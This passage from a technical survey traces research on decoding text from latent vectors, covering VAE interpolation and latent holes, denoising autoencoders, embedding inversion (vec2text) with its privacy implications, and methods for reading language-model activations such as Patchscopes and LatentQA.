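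In a second analysis, Xu and colleagues looked for gaps more directly, using a method from topology that groups nearby sample points and links the groups that overlap. The encodings of an image VAE formed one connected piece, while those of the text VAE fell into many separate pieces, at every level of detail they tried.

Their remedy was to split the encoding in two and restrict the mean of one part to

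μ = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p_K e_K

where the vectors e₁, …, e_K are learned and at right angles to one another, and the weights p₁, …, p_K are positive and add up to 1. A straight line between two such means can't leave the permitted region, because averaging two sets of weights gives another valid set. Further terms in the loss encourage the encoder to fill the region. In this part of the encoding, the samples formed one connected piece, and changing the sentiment barely altered the probability of the vectors. The pizza was now "full of spicy" and "delicious", so the topic survived even if the grammar didn't.

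Li, Peng and Lin (2021), in *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation*, looked for gaps from the decoder's side. They moved through the latent space in tiny steps and computed, for each step,

(distance between the two outputs) / (distance between the two vectors)

A vector counted as lying in a "hole" if this ratio was far above the usual range. They tested five kinds of VAE on four collections of text and gathered 10,000 holes for each of the 20 combinations. Holes were widespread, and one run found more than 200 in a cube with sides of about 0.1, in a latent space more than 5 wide.

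A vector in a hole and its neighbour could decode to completely unrelated sentences. In one case, the vector in the hole gave "a crowd smiles at people", and its neighbour gave "an old man plays with his dogs". In a space ordered by meaning, vectors this close together should give related sentences.

Still, some of these "holes" may simply be borders between sentences, since text has to change in jumps. In the abrupt version of the toy case, the output changes completely over a tiny step at t = 0.5, so the ratio there would be enormous even though nothing is missing from the space. The jump itself is less informative than how little the sentences on either side have in common.

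Li and colleagues also used a language model to measure the perplexity of sentences decoded from the holes. For the standard VAE on Yelp, it was 428, compared with 386 for sentences from ordinary vectors nearby. An untrained VAE given the same vectors produced strings of random words, with a perplexity of 18,241. They concluded that the holes hold some information from the training texts, whereas Xu and colleagues had supposed that they were vacant.

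That doesn't follow from this comparison, because the untrained network differs from the trained one in its decoder as well as its latent space. A trained decoder will write better English than an untrained one from any vector, even a meaningless one. The comparison needs a control that gives the trained decoder vectors unrelated to any sentence. The two groups' findings are also compatible, because the decoder can write passable sentences from a region the encoder leaves empty. During interpolation, fluency hardly drops even where the output jumps between unrelated sentences.

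### Training for a better order

Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Educating Text Autoencoders*, showed that the training objective of some autoencoders does not favor placing similar sentences near each other in the latent space. They studied adversarial autoencoders, which, unlike VAEs, use a third network called the discriminator. It learns to distinguish encodings from random draws from the prior, while the encoder learns to produce encodings that the discriminator cannot distinguish from those draws. This controls the overall distribution of encodings, but not which sentence is assigned to which point.

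They assumed that the encoder can assign sentences to points in any way, and that the decoder is limited only in how fast its probabilities can change:

|log p(x | z₁) − log p(x | z₂)| ≤ L‖z₁ − z₂‖

for some fixed L. They then proved that every one-to-one assignment of the training sentences to the available points allows the same best reconstruction loss. To this objective, sentences are just labels. If two sentences swap places, the decoder can swap its outputs and do equally well. The proof describes ideal training with very powerful networks, and real training may still favour some order. But in a small experiment with five clusters of similar strings of 0s and 1s, an adversarial autoencoder reconstructed every string perfectly and still jumbled the clusters together.

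Their remedy was a denoising version that deletes words from the input at random and trains the decoder to restore the original sentence. "The food was good" and "the food was great" can both become "the food was". The encoder gives identical inputs identical vectors, so the decoder sometimes has to give probability to both sentences from one point. Since its probabilities can't change quickly between nearby points, this is easier if the encodings of the two sentences are already close. Shen and colleagues proved that, with two pairs of similar sentences and two pairs of nearby points, the best assignment puts similar sentences at nearby points. With denoising, the clusters in the string experiment stayed apart.

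On Yelp reviews, they found each sentence's ten nearest neighbours by edit distance, which counts how many words must change to turn one sentence into another. The denoising network placed these neighbours close together in the latent space 1.5 to 2 times as often as the ordinary network. But edit distance measures shared words, so it counts a synonym as a full change, and training with deleted words teaches the network to group sentences by the words they share. Denoising therefore organises the latent space by wording, which often but not always matches meaning.

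Denoising also made directions in the space more useful. Shen and colleagues subtracted the average encoding of 100 present-tense sentences from that of 100 past-tense ones and used the difference to change the tense of new sentences. By an automatic measure, this worked 50.3 per cent of the time with denoising and 9.7 per cent without. For sentiment, longer steps caused the same problem that Xu and colleagues had found. Doubling the step raised the success rate from 36.2 to 91.8 per cent but reduced the BLEU overlap with the original sentence from 40.9 to 7.3.

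The only evidence on interpolation is a few printed examples. Between "fried dumplings are a must" and a longer version that adds "if you ever visit this place", the ordinary network produced "the dumplings are a must if you worst", while the denoising network produced "fried dumplings are a must in this place". The second output is clearly better, but the two endpoints share most of their words, so little had to change between them.

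Livne, Swersky and Fleet (2020), in *SentenceMIM*, changed the loss instead of the input. The two losses below are averages over vectors z drawn from the encoder's distribution for x:

VAE: −log p(x | z) + log q(z | x) − log p(z)

SentenceMIM: −log p(x | z) − ½ log q(z | x) − ½ log p(z)

The important difference is the sign of log q(z | x), a term that is large when the encoder gives a sentence a narrow region. SentenceMIM rewards narrow regions, whereas a VAE penalises them and so ends up ignoring the vector. The table compares three networks with the same design and 512 numbers per encoding, trained on the Penn Treebank. Losses are in nats per sentence.

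| Training | Loss with the right vector | Loss with a random vector | Share of words recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 108.5 | 108.9 | 0.12 |
| Plain autoencoder | 62.1 | 102.9 | 0.67 |
| SentenceMIM | 59.2 | 133.7 | 0.68 |

The random vector is a useful control. It made almost no difference to the VAE, which had collapsed, but more than doubled SentenceMIM's loss, so SentenceMIM's decoder clearly uses its vector.

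Whether the space has a useful order is less clear. Livne and colleagues estimated the entropy of the encodings, a measure of how spread out they are, and found them much more tightly clustered than a bell curve with the same variance. For encodings of 128 numbers, the entropy was 0.55 times that of the bell curve, compared with 1.24 times for the VAE. No distribution can have more entropy than a bell curve with the same variance, so the VAE's ratio of 1.24 shows that the estimates are rough. Clustering may also have drawbacks for interpolation, because a line from one cluster to another has to cross the space between them.

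The path printed by Livne and colleagues runs from a five-star review praising the food and beer to a one-star review about a filthy patio and a server touching his hair. The text in between includes "awesome food! just kidding, beer selection is great", then "cleanliness is awesome!", followed by mentions of a polite server and hand sanitizer. Like the plain autoencoder's path in 2015, this one combines words from both ends without producing an intermediate meaning. Livne and colleagues drew the words at random instead of decoding greedily, so some of the changes along the path come from chance.

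Earlier, in *Natural Language Multitasking*, Brunner, Wang and colleagues (2018) tried to organise the space of sentence vectors by training the encoder on several tasks. Their networks read and wrote text from European Parliament debates one character at a time. One decoder rebuilt the English sentence, and others translated it into German or French or labelled each word's part of speech, all from the same vector.

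To test the effect, they filled 13 sentence patterns, such as "The [noun] is [adjective]", with 100 random sets of words each, and added a category of blank sentences. A clustering algorithm then sorted the encodings into 14 groups. It misplaced 51 sentences when the network was trained only to rebuild its input, 22 when German translation was added, 8 when part-of-speech labelling was added instead, and none when both were added. Even without the added tasks, under 4 per cent of the sentences were misplaced. The patterns also differ in length and in their fixed words, so grammar may not be all that separates them.

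The difference was larger at midpoints. Between "Is this what we want?" and a sentence about informing the consumer, a network trained to rebuild sentences and translate them into German produced "Whin to shakin the weaknes fan?" Brunner and colleagues report that adding the part-of-speech task gave more plausible sentences with fewer made-up words. It also helped with arithmetic on encodings, where three of five sums worked, up from none. For example, "I am one" minus "I am two" plus "You are two" gave "You are one".

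The labels may have produced this improvement, but the better network also had encodings of 256 numbers instead of 1,024, and it rebuilt its input less accurately. A decoder with less exact information benefits more from learning what English looks like, which alone could reduce the number of made-up words. Two printed paths per network are too few to separate these causes.

Optimus, a VAE from 2020, starts with BERT as its encoder and GPT-2 as its decoder, both already trained on large amounts of text. Livne and colleagues credit it with strong results at predicting text, but note that it needs carefully designed measures against posterior collapse. It also makes it harder to tell whether a smooth path comes from the vector or the decoder, because GPT-2 could write fluent English before it was connected to a sentence encoding.

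### Scoring a path

The simplest way to score a path is to measure the fluency of its sentences with a separate language model, as Li and colleagues did in their work on holes. But a decoder can score well by writing the same common sentence at every point. To address a similar problem with sentences decoded from random vectors, Shen and colleagues trained a second language model on the decoded sentences and tested it on real ones. A decoder that repeats itself scores poorly on this test.

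Another check is whether a sentence in the middle shares words with A, B or both. The common sentence C in the toy case would fail this check, but "horses are to buy any animal", from Bowman's plain autoencoder, would do well even though it isn't fluent. Fluency and overlap need to be used together because each catches a failure that the other misses. Even a sentence that does well on both can reverse what the endpoints say.

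Zhang (2026), in *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models*, scored the path as a whole. Smoothness is

d(s₀, s_T) / [d(s₀, s₁) + d(s₁, s₂) + … + d(s_{T−1}, s_T)]

where s₀ to s_T are the decoded sentences in order and d is the Word Mover's Distance, which is small when two sentences use related words. A path that heads straight for its target scores 1, and one that wanders scores less. The table gives averages over 200 pairs of sentences from a collection of simple scientific explanations.

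| Network | Average smoothness |
|---|---|
| BERT and GPT-2 autoencoder, encodings regrouped by role and word | 0.282 |
| The same autoencoder, unchanged | 0.259 |
| Optimus | 0.220 |
| VAE with an adjusted KL weight | 0.198 |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 0.142 |
| Denoising adversarial autoencoder | 0.055 |

Two of these results are surprising. The plain autoencoder beat Optimus, a VAE that also combines BERT with GPT-2, even though VAEs are usually said to make the space smoother. Denoising came last, well below the ordinary adversarial autoencoder that it had seemed to improve on in the dumpling example. These results don't refute the earlier work, because the texts were different from Shen's and the table compares networks of very different designs, but they do show that a few printed paths can establish little.

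The measure has a serious flaw, though. If the decoder outputs sentence A for the first half of the path and sentence B for the second, the only step with any length is the one from A to B, so the score is a perfect 1. Suppose the decoder also outputs a sentence C in between. If the distance from A to B is 1 and C is 0.8 from each, the score falls to 1/1.6, or about 0.63. A sudden switch therefore scores higher than a path through another sentence, and a high score can't show that the sentences in the middle have intermediate meanings.

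Zhang's other, more specific test measures whether the sentences between two endpoints keep a word that both endpoints use in the same role, such as "require" as the main verb or "animals" as the doer of the action. On a path from "humans require freshwater for survival" to "animals require food to survive", Optimus kept "require" in five of the ten sentences shown. In the others, humans produced, converted, made or ate food, or had a positive effect on a plant's survival.

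Zhang then added a reversible network that rearranges the autoencoder's encodings, and trained it to pull together sentences that share a role and a word. All ten sentences now kept "require", while humans changed to "nonhumans" and then to animals, and water changed to food. Across 200 random pairs with a shared role and word, this version kept the shared feature more often than Optimus did, especially when that feature was the main verb.

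This is a better test than fluency because it defines in advance what should stay the same. It also detects changes in the decoder's output that a probe would miss. A simple classifier could already distinguish four common verbs using Optimus's encodings, with 91.1 per cent accuracy before the rearrangement and 92.2 per cent after it. A linear probe that detects "require" at both ends of a straight line must also detect it at every point between them, because any weighted average of two positive scores is positive, yet the decoder wrote other verbs there.

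We need a baseline before we can attribute the whole result to the vector. "Require" is common in this collection, so some of the sentences would contain it by chance, and decoding random vectors would show how many. The test also measures the property that the rearranged network was trained to have. It covers only what the endpoints share and sets no criterion for the parts that differ, where a meaning halfway between the two would have to appear.

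None of these scores counts how often the same middle sentence appears between unrelated pairs, which would directly reveal any sentence the decoder tends to produce whatever the endpoints. "Animals require food for survival" appears twice on the Optimus path and four times in a row on the other one, and decoding a few hundred paths with different endpoints would show whether it is specific to this pair. The scores also don't measure whether readers, given only A, B and a shuffled list of the sentences between them, could put that list in order.

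## 2019 to 2026: Recovering text from vectors that were not trained to be decoded

In most of the experiments so far, the encoder and decoder were trained together, so the encoder learned to produce vectors that its decoder could decode. From 2019, researchers increasingly tried decoding without this joint training. Some searched for vectors that would make an ordinary language model generate a chosen sentence. Others trained decoders to recover text from embeddings, the vectors used to search and compare texts.

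### Searching for a vector that produces a sentence

Subramani, Bowman and Cho (2019), in *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?*, used no encoder at all. They trained LSTM language models on news sentences and froze the weights. For each test sentence x, they then looked for the vector z that maximises

Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z)

The search starts from a random z, calculates how a small change in each of its numbers would change this total, adjusts z and repeats. The model adds z to its hidden state before every word, so the information in z doesn't fade as the sentence goes on. Beam search then turns the final z back into text.

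The small, medium and large models pass 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 numbers from one word to the next. If z was shorter than that, a fixed matrix of random weights expanded it to that length. The table gives average BLEU scores for 100 sentences, with ten random starts for each.

| Numbers in z | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 15.2 |
| 512 | 40.0 | 41.1 | 54.8 |
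| 1,024 | 71.3 | 57.3 | 69.5 |
| 2,048 | 73.1 | 91.2 | 77.0 |
| 4,096 | 74.0 | 89.4 | 99.8 |
| 8,192 | 81.1 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

Recovery improved until z was about as long as the model's own state, and then mostly levelled off. When z had 4,096 numbers, the large model's exact-match score was 99 per cent. (The paper defines this score as the share of correct tokens, but it is probably the share of sentences recovered in full, because many of the reported scores are lower than the share of tokens correct before the first error. That would be impossible under the paper's definition.) Lack of room doesn't explain why shorter vectors failed, since 128 32-bit numbers could in principle specify more than 280 tokens.

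Each z came from a separate search, as did the vectors of Kuratov and colleagues, so these scores measure which sentences the decoder can be made to produce. Changing only the decoder also changes the score. With 1,024 numbers in z, the small model scored 42.2 after training on 10 million sentences and 71.3 after training on 50 million.

We can think of z as a set of corrections to a particular model's predictions, needed only where the model would otherwise choose the wrong word. This fits the large model's results. It recovered transcripts of TED talks almost perfectly. It also recovered many short strings of random tokens, which a language model can't predict, but its score on random strings dropped quickly beyond 25 tokens. A model that made different mistakes would need different corrections, so we shouldn't expect z to describe the sentence in a way that another network could use.

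The vectors were also hard to find. Adam, a standard optimiser, never scored above 1 BLEU, so Subramani and colleagues had to use a slower method. They concluded that a simple encoder was unlikely to produce such vectors without further work.

### Different vectors for the same sentence

Subramani and Suresh (2020), in *Discovering Useful Sentence Representations from Large Pretrained Language Models*, repeated the experiment with GPT-2, whose internal vectors have 768 numbers. Adam now worked well, but the results depended heavily on where they added z. The BLEU score was 44.6 when they added z only to the input, 3.3 when they added it only before the final step, and 98.8 when they added it to the input and every layer. On a larger set of sentences from films, books, news and Wikipedia, the score rose from 35.3 when z had 192 numbers to 98.4 when it had 768.

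They ran each search from four random starting points and found that different vectors could recover the same sentence perfectly. This makes it difficult to treat z as the sentence's meaning. If two vectors both produce "it's a long and a sad story", any interpretation of one has to fit the other. A simple test would be to decode points on the line between them. If the region between the two vectors represents that sentence, every point should produce it.

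Subramani and Suresh instead decoded points on the lines between the vectors of different sentences. One path began at "Mine is a long and a sad tale!", went through "It's a long and a sad story" and "It's a long-running civil war", and ended at a sentence about a civil war cemetery. They saw some awareness of synonyms in this path. Replacing "tale" with "story" does keep the meaning, but a long story and a long-running war share little besides the word "long". On a path from a sentence about a woman who is a riddle to one about the Taiwan stock exchange, GPT-2 wrote about a voice that was "a little more raspy than usual", a detail in neither sentence. On another path, the output degenerated into the letter B repeated many times.

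In 2022, Subramani, Suresh and Peters steered GPT-2 by adding and subtracting such vectors, which changed the sentiment of its sentences. Steering gives better evidence that the vectors encode meaning than recovering text does, because one change has to have the same effect on many sentences.

### Decoders for ready-made embeddings

Kerscher and Eger (2020), in *Vec2Sent*, trained a separate recurrent decoder for each of nine existing methods of computing sentence embeddings, using 1.4 million news sentences of at most 15 tokens. The decoders all had the same design and training text, so differences in their output should mostly reflect the embeddings. The rankings of the methods also changed little with a simpler decoder or a seventh of the training sentences.

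They tested the decoders on 10,000 new sentences. The table shows five of the nine methods. InferSent is an encoder trained on labelled sentence pairs, QuickThought is a variant of skip-thought that classifies neighbouring sentences instead of generating them, and SBERT is a version of BERT adapted to comparing sentences. The last column gives each method's rank among all nine, based on how useful its embeddings were in 14 standard tasks, such as judging sentiment or similarity.

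| Embedding | BLEU | All words right, in any order (%) | Exact match (%) | Rank on standard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 33.5 | 43.2 | 15.2 | 7 |
| Largest values from averages of three words | 37.9 | 17.3 | 15.0 | 8 |
| InferSent | 53.5 | 23.2 | 21.2 | 3 |
| QuickThought | 48.1 | 22.3 | 20.0 | 2 |
| SBERT | 21.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 1 |

In the first row, the decoder reproduced 15.2 per cent of the sentences exactly even though averaging discards word order, so it must have inferred the order from its knowledge of English. An exact match can therefore contain information that was not in the vector.

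When the decoder guessed the word order wrongly, it could change the meaning completely. In one test sentence, a man named Stoller is quoted as saying that the point is that he's not sure. From the averaged vectors, the decoder wrote that he is sure and that it is the point. From SBERT's embedding, it wrote that somebody doesn't know and that it's his question, which is closer in meaning but uses mostly different words. From the InferSent and QuickThought embeddings, it got nearly everything right except the name, which became Bernstein and Spector respectively. The vectors may have encoded only that there was a surname, or the decoder may have been unable to recover which one.

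SBERT had the lowest BLEU score of the nine methods but the best results on the standard tasks, so an embedding can evidently be useful even when this kind of decoder can't recover the wording from it. Still, exact match had an average correlation of 0.59 with performance on the standard tasks, compared with 0.23 for a probe that detects individual words. Conneau and colleagues had found that the word probe predicted performance well, so the result probably depends on which encoders are compared.

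The share of sentences in the right order, among those with all the right words, was an even better predictor, with a correlation of 0.69. This correlation is less certain, because the printed shares for three of the nine methods don't match the numbers they should be based on. For LASER, an encoder derived from translation networks, the paper gives 96.5 per cent, but its figures imply 55 per cent.

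Kerscher and Eger gave a formula for points between two embeddings, but the results they printed combine three. They took the embedding of "he is a doctor", subtracted that of "his name is robert" and added that of "her name is julia". The result decoded to "she is a doctor" with QuickThought and InferSent, but to "she is a nurse" with LASER. Kerscher and Eger read this as a sign of gender bias in LASER. All three decoders learned from the same news stories, so the stories alone don't explain the difference. But this is only one example, and separately trained decoders can differ by chance.

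### Guessing a text and correcting it

The decoders in Vec2Sent had one attempt at each sentence. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced a method called vec2text that checks its own guesses. If φ is the embedding model and e is the embedding of an unknown text, the aim is to find the text x that maximises

cos(φ(x), e)

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

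Vec2text first writes a guess from the embedding e, as an ordinary decoder would, and then computes the guess's embedding. A second network receives both embeddings, their difference and the words of the guess, and writes a corrected text. Vec2text repeats the embedding and correction steps many times. In its strongest version, it keeps several candidates at each round and prefers those with embeddings closest to e.

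Morris and colleagues tested it on GTR, an open embedding model with 768 numbers, and on OpenAI's ada-002, which has 1,536.

| Embedding and length of text | Method | BLEU | Exact match (%) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR, 32 tokens | First guess | 31.9 | 0.0 | 0.91 |
| GTR, 32 tokens | 1 correction | 50.7 | 0.0 | 0.96 |
| GTR, 32 tokens | 50 corrections | 85.4 | 40.6 | 0.99 |
| GTR, 32 tokens | 50 corrections, several candidates | 97.3 | 92.0 | 0.99 |
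| ada-002, about 32 tokens | 50 corrections, several candidates | 83.4 | 60.9 | 0.99 |
| ada-002, about 81 tokens | 50 corrections, several candidates | 55.0 | 8.0 | 0.99 |

The GTR embeddings contained the wording of these texts, but it was hard to extract. A single pass recovered none of the texts exactly, while 50 rounds of correction recovered 92 per cent. The corrections also reduce the influence of the decoder's prior knowledge. If the first guess is a common phrase that the original didn't contain, its embedding will usually differ from e, and the second network can use the difference to correct the guess.

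Names are a good test of this, because a decoder can't work out a patient's surname from the rest of a medical note. Morris and colleagues used hospital notes cut to 32 tokens, with invented names in place of the real ones. The first guess recovered 10.8 per cent of full names and the corrected text recovered 89.2 per cent, although only 26 per cent of the notes were reproduced exactly. In one note the method turned "Rhona Arntson" into "Rhona Arpson", so the embedding of that note had preserved at least part of the spelling.

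Longer texts were much harder to recover. BLEU was 95.5 for questions averaging about 16 tokens but 14.5 for news articles of 128 tokens. The questions and articles differ in more than length, but the two ada-002 results in the table, both from one collection of web passages, show the same decline.

Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the embeddings lowered the quality of search results by about 2 per cent but cut the BLEU score of the recovered text to 13 per cent of its original value. Perhaps the general direction of an embedding identifies the topic, which is enough for search, while the exact wording depends on finer differences. However, the correcting network had trained on embeddings without noise, so it may have failed to recover some information that was still in the vector.

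### Checking the result on other embeddings

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main findings with small discrepancies. They used the networks that Morris and colleagues had released instead of training new ones, so their work confirms the reported scores more than it tests the training method. They too found that performance depended heavily on text length.

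They also tried passwords from a leaked list, such as "lamborghin1", and recovered some of the difficult ones. Such a password has little meaning for an embedding to capture, and a language model is unlikely to guess the whole string. The vectors must have contained a good deal of information about the characters themselves, even though people use these models to compare texts by meaning.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained new versions of vec2text for GTR and two commercial models. They used texts of 60 to 80 characters, with 800 in each category. The table shows the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

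| Type of text | GTR | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions about health | 14.8 | 47.4 | 31.6 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| The same instructions, paraphrased | 8.1 | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| Wikipedia | 9.0 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Computer code | 6.0 | 9.8 | 7.0 |

Their recovery rate for Wikipedia texts with GTR was 9 per cent, compared with 92 per cent in the original paper, although their texts were shorter. They allowed at most five corrections, kept only one candidate and trained on web passages instead of Wikipedia. Both papers used the same embedding model, so we can infer little about how much information a vector holds from a low recovery rate alone.

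Health instructions may have been easiest because many of them follow the same pattern, such as "What are the symptoms of …". A decoder that has learned the pattern needs to recover only the name of the disease from the vector. Exact recovery fell for all three embeddings when a language model reworded the general instructions without changing their meaning, which is consistent with this explanation. The new wording may have been less like the text the decoder was trained on, though Elaasar and Lopes caution that the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

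They did not test their decoders with embeddings from other texts, the control that Li used in *ReconSpan*. The omission matters little for exact matches, since a decoder would almost never write the right 70 characters by luck. It matters more for BERTScore, which gives credit for words with similar meanings. Elaasar and Lopes report seemingly high scores, above 87 out of 100, for all their prose.

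An experiment on brain recordings suggests how high a poor BERTScore can be. In *The Semantic Bottleneck*, Landau, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) predicted sentence embeddings from magnetic recordings of a person listening to Sherlock Holmes stories, and turned the embeddings into text. The text scored 83.0, but a control using noise scored 81.9, so nearly all of the 83.0 was available without any information from the brain. Scores on different texts aren't strictly comparable, but a score of 87 is clearly much closer to the bottom of the useful range than it appears.

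This work matters for privacy because many organisations store embeddings on the assumption that nobody can read them. Morris and colleagues recommend protecting embeddings as carefully as the original text. Seputis and colleagues found that adding noise or storing the numbers less precisely reduced recovery. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) report in *Embedding Inference Attack* that all the recovery methods they surveyed need either access to the embedding model or a set of texts with their embeddings.

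### A matching vector is not a recovered text

Later methods tried to avoid training a new decoder for every embedding model. Raelijohn and colleagues describe one, ZSInvert, in which a language model proposes texts and a search favours those whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the target vector. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared ZSInvert with vec2text on GTR and GTE, two open embedding models. BLEU is on a scale from 0 to 1 here.

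| Embedding | Method | Cosine | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR | ZSInvert | 0.857 | 0.013 |
| GTR | Vec2text | 0.950 | 0.625 |
| GTE | ZSInvert | 0.964 | 0.010 |
| GTE | Vec2text | 0.921 | 0.439 |

On GTE, the texts from ZSInvert matched the target embeddings better than those from vec2text, but the ZSInvert texts shared almost no wording with the originals. The results show that a text can have a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the target embedding and a BLEU score of 0.01 against the original text. The comparison between the methods was not fair, because ZSInvert worked from vectors with added noise and vec2text from clean ones.

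GTE's embeddings contain more of the wording than this search recovered. Without noise, the original text has a cosine of exactly 1 with its own embedding, so a different text that reaches only 0.964 is a worse match. The vector therefore still distinguishes the two texts, and the search stopped short of the best answer. Vec2text confirmed this by recovering far more of the wording from the same embedding model.

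A faithful paraphrase can have a BLEU score of zero, so a score of 0.01 doesn't mean that the meaning was lost. ZSInvert's texts shared few words with the originals even when word order was ignored, with an overlap score of 0.12 to 0.15 out of 1. They might be paraphrases, or odd strings that happen to have the right embedding. Someone would have to read them to find out, because the two scores don't distinguish between these possibilities.

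A cosine is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In the experiments of Morris and colleagues, an older decoder based on GPT-2 reached a cosine of 0.76 with a BLEU score of only 1.0 out of 100. With ada-002, vec2text's first guesses had a cosine of 0.94 or 0.95, though fewer than 1 per cent were exact. On that model, cosines therefore run only from about 0.94 for a rough guess to 1 for a perfect copy.

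### Decoding and altering descriptions of clinical trials

Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *ctELM*, relied mainly on cosine similarity to judge a system that turns embeddings of medical abstracts into text. The abstracts describe clinical trials and average 304 tokens, and each has an embedding of 1,024 numbers. A small network converts the embedding into a vector that Llama-3.1-8B can take in place of a word, so a prompt can ask for an abstract's text while supplying only its embedding. Ondov and colleagues trained the system on about 190,000 abstracts. Its tasks included rewriting an abstract, summarising it in plain language and listing the differences between two trials.

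The best version's abstracts had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with the originals. A retrained vec2text scored 0.82, even though it received a separate embedding for each section of the abstract. Ondov and colleagues read 25 of ctELM's outputs and found errors that the cosine scores did not reflect. A trial of the drug tropisetron became a trial of granisetron, which treats the same condition. A study of 463 patients became one of 1,000. "Daily interruption of sedation" became "daily sedation", which is nearly the opposite treatment. When a language model judged whether the abstracts described the same trial as the originals, ctELM averaged only 0.34 out of 1.

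They then averaged the embeddings of two randomly chosen abstracts and decoded the result. Two medical experts each saw pairs consisting of a real abstract and one generated this way, and tried to pick the real one. They chose wrongly in 22 of 50 pairs, close to the 25 expected from guessing. With Vec2text's output, they chose wrongly in only 1 of 50, although Vec2text had the easier task of decoding the embeddings of real abstracts.

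Ondov and colleagues took this as a sign that ctELM had learned what plausible trials look like throughout the space. Their follow-up suggests that much of the plausibility comes from the language model in ctELM, because changing that model affected the results far more than changing the kind of vector. With a separate language model as the judge, ctELM's abstracts passed as real 39 per cent of the time when the embedding came from a real abstract and 40 per cent when it was an average of two. The figures fell to 31 and 29 per cent when a 4-billion-parameter model replaced Llama, and to 12 and 13 per cent with a 1-billion-parameter model.

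Abstracts decoded from averaged embeddings had a cosine of 0.82 or 0.83 with the average in the larger training runs. This sounds like a good match to a point between two trials, but copying one of the original abstracts could do as well. If two embeddings of length 1 have a cosine of c with each other, each has a cosine of

√((1 + c) / 2)

with their average. This is above 0.82 whenever c is greater than about 0.35, and two abstracts about clinical trials could easily be that similar. The score can't establish that a text combines the two trials unless we also know how well each original would have scored.

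The printed examples are more convincing. One average combined a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for depressed teenagers with a study of why patients leave a hypertension trial. The decoded text described cognitive behavioural therapy to help people with poorly controlled hypertension take their medicine and to relieve their depression. Llama's knowledge of medicine no doubt helped make the text coherent, but the choice of subjects must have come from the vector. The text also combines ideas from both sources, unlike "horses are to buy any animal". But there are only three such examples, each showing a single section of an abstract.

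Finally, Ondov and colleagues looked for directions that represent the sex and age of a trial's participants. For sex, they collected 25 abstracts about men and 25 about women, and had a language model write a version of each with the sexes reversed. They then trained a linear classifier to separate the abstracts about men from those about women, and used the direction that best distinguished them. Adding this direction to the embeddings of other trials changed the participants in the decoded abstracts from men to women, and subtracting it did the reverse. The change was complete when the added vector was about as long as the embedding. Shorter vectors gave mixed results, including some abstracts that mentioned both sexes or neither. The results for age were similar.

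Including the reversed versions was sensible because it made the two groups alike in everything except sex. But the measurement covered only the property that was supposed to change, so we don't know how often the drug or the disease changed too. That could have happened, given the errors ctELM made with unaltered embeddings.

The experiment shows that ctELM uses these directions when it writes. It doesn't show whether the embedding model uses them, because Ondov and colleagues attached Llama afterwards and the embedding model never writes anything. Its vectors are used to compare texts, so one could test whether it uses the sex direction by removing that direction and checking whether a search returns different trials.

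## 2024 to 2026: Putting the activations of language models into words

The translation networks of 2014 encoded each sentence as one vector. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, keeps a separate vector for every token and updates these vectors in a series of layers, using attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a sentence of 20 tokens produces 640 activation vectors, or about 2.6 million numbers.

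A language model produces an activation for each token at each layer, so no single activation has to summarise the sentence. The activation at the last word of "the capital of France is" may hold that word, something about the topic and a tentative prediction of "Paris", while the rest of the information stays at other positions, where later layers can use it. Reading an activation therefore requires choosing a token and a layer, and failing to find something there doesn't show that the model lacks it.

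The decoder can now also be a capable language model that takes a vector as part of its prompt and answers a question about it. Such a model is far more flexible than a decoder that can only reproduce a sentence, but it also has far more knowledge of its own, so its answer may come from that knowledge rather than from the vector.

### Inserting an activation into a prompt

In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) describe a general procedure that requires no training. They run a model on a text and save the activation h at one token and layer. Then they run the model on a second prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "The capital of X is". At a chosen layer of this second run, they replace the activation at X with h, and the model then writes a continuation. To use a different model for the second run, they can first convert h with a learned function. *SelfIE*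 (2024) describes a similar method, in which a language model explains its own activations.

The second prompt doesn't contain the original text, so h is the model's only source of information about that text. But the continuation can also include information that comes from the model rather than from h, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if the continuation is "Paris", h may have encoded only "France".

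In one example, they read the activation at the last word of "Alexander the Great" after successive layers. The output changed from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander. We would expect the first two from a model that receives little more than the word "Great" and completes it with something famous. The change to Alexander is better evidence about the activation, because his name was not in the second prompt.

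They also applied Patchscopes to questions that take two steps of factual reasoning, where a model could manage each step but often failed to combine them. The model answered 19.57 per cent correctly normally, 35.71 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning first, and 50 per cent with Patchscopes. The activations evidently carried information that the model could have used but hadn't, although the experiment didn't test whether a verbal description of them would be accurate.

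### Training a model to answer questions about activations

A model that has never received an activation in place of a word may misinterpret it. LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model to answer questions about activations. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, each training example combines activations with a question and its answer. A commercial language model writes a prompt that gives the target model some trait or goal, along with a question and answer about it. The describing model learns to give that answer from the activations. In one example, the user has asked for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics, the question is how the assistant engages the user, and the answer is that it presents such paradoxes.

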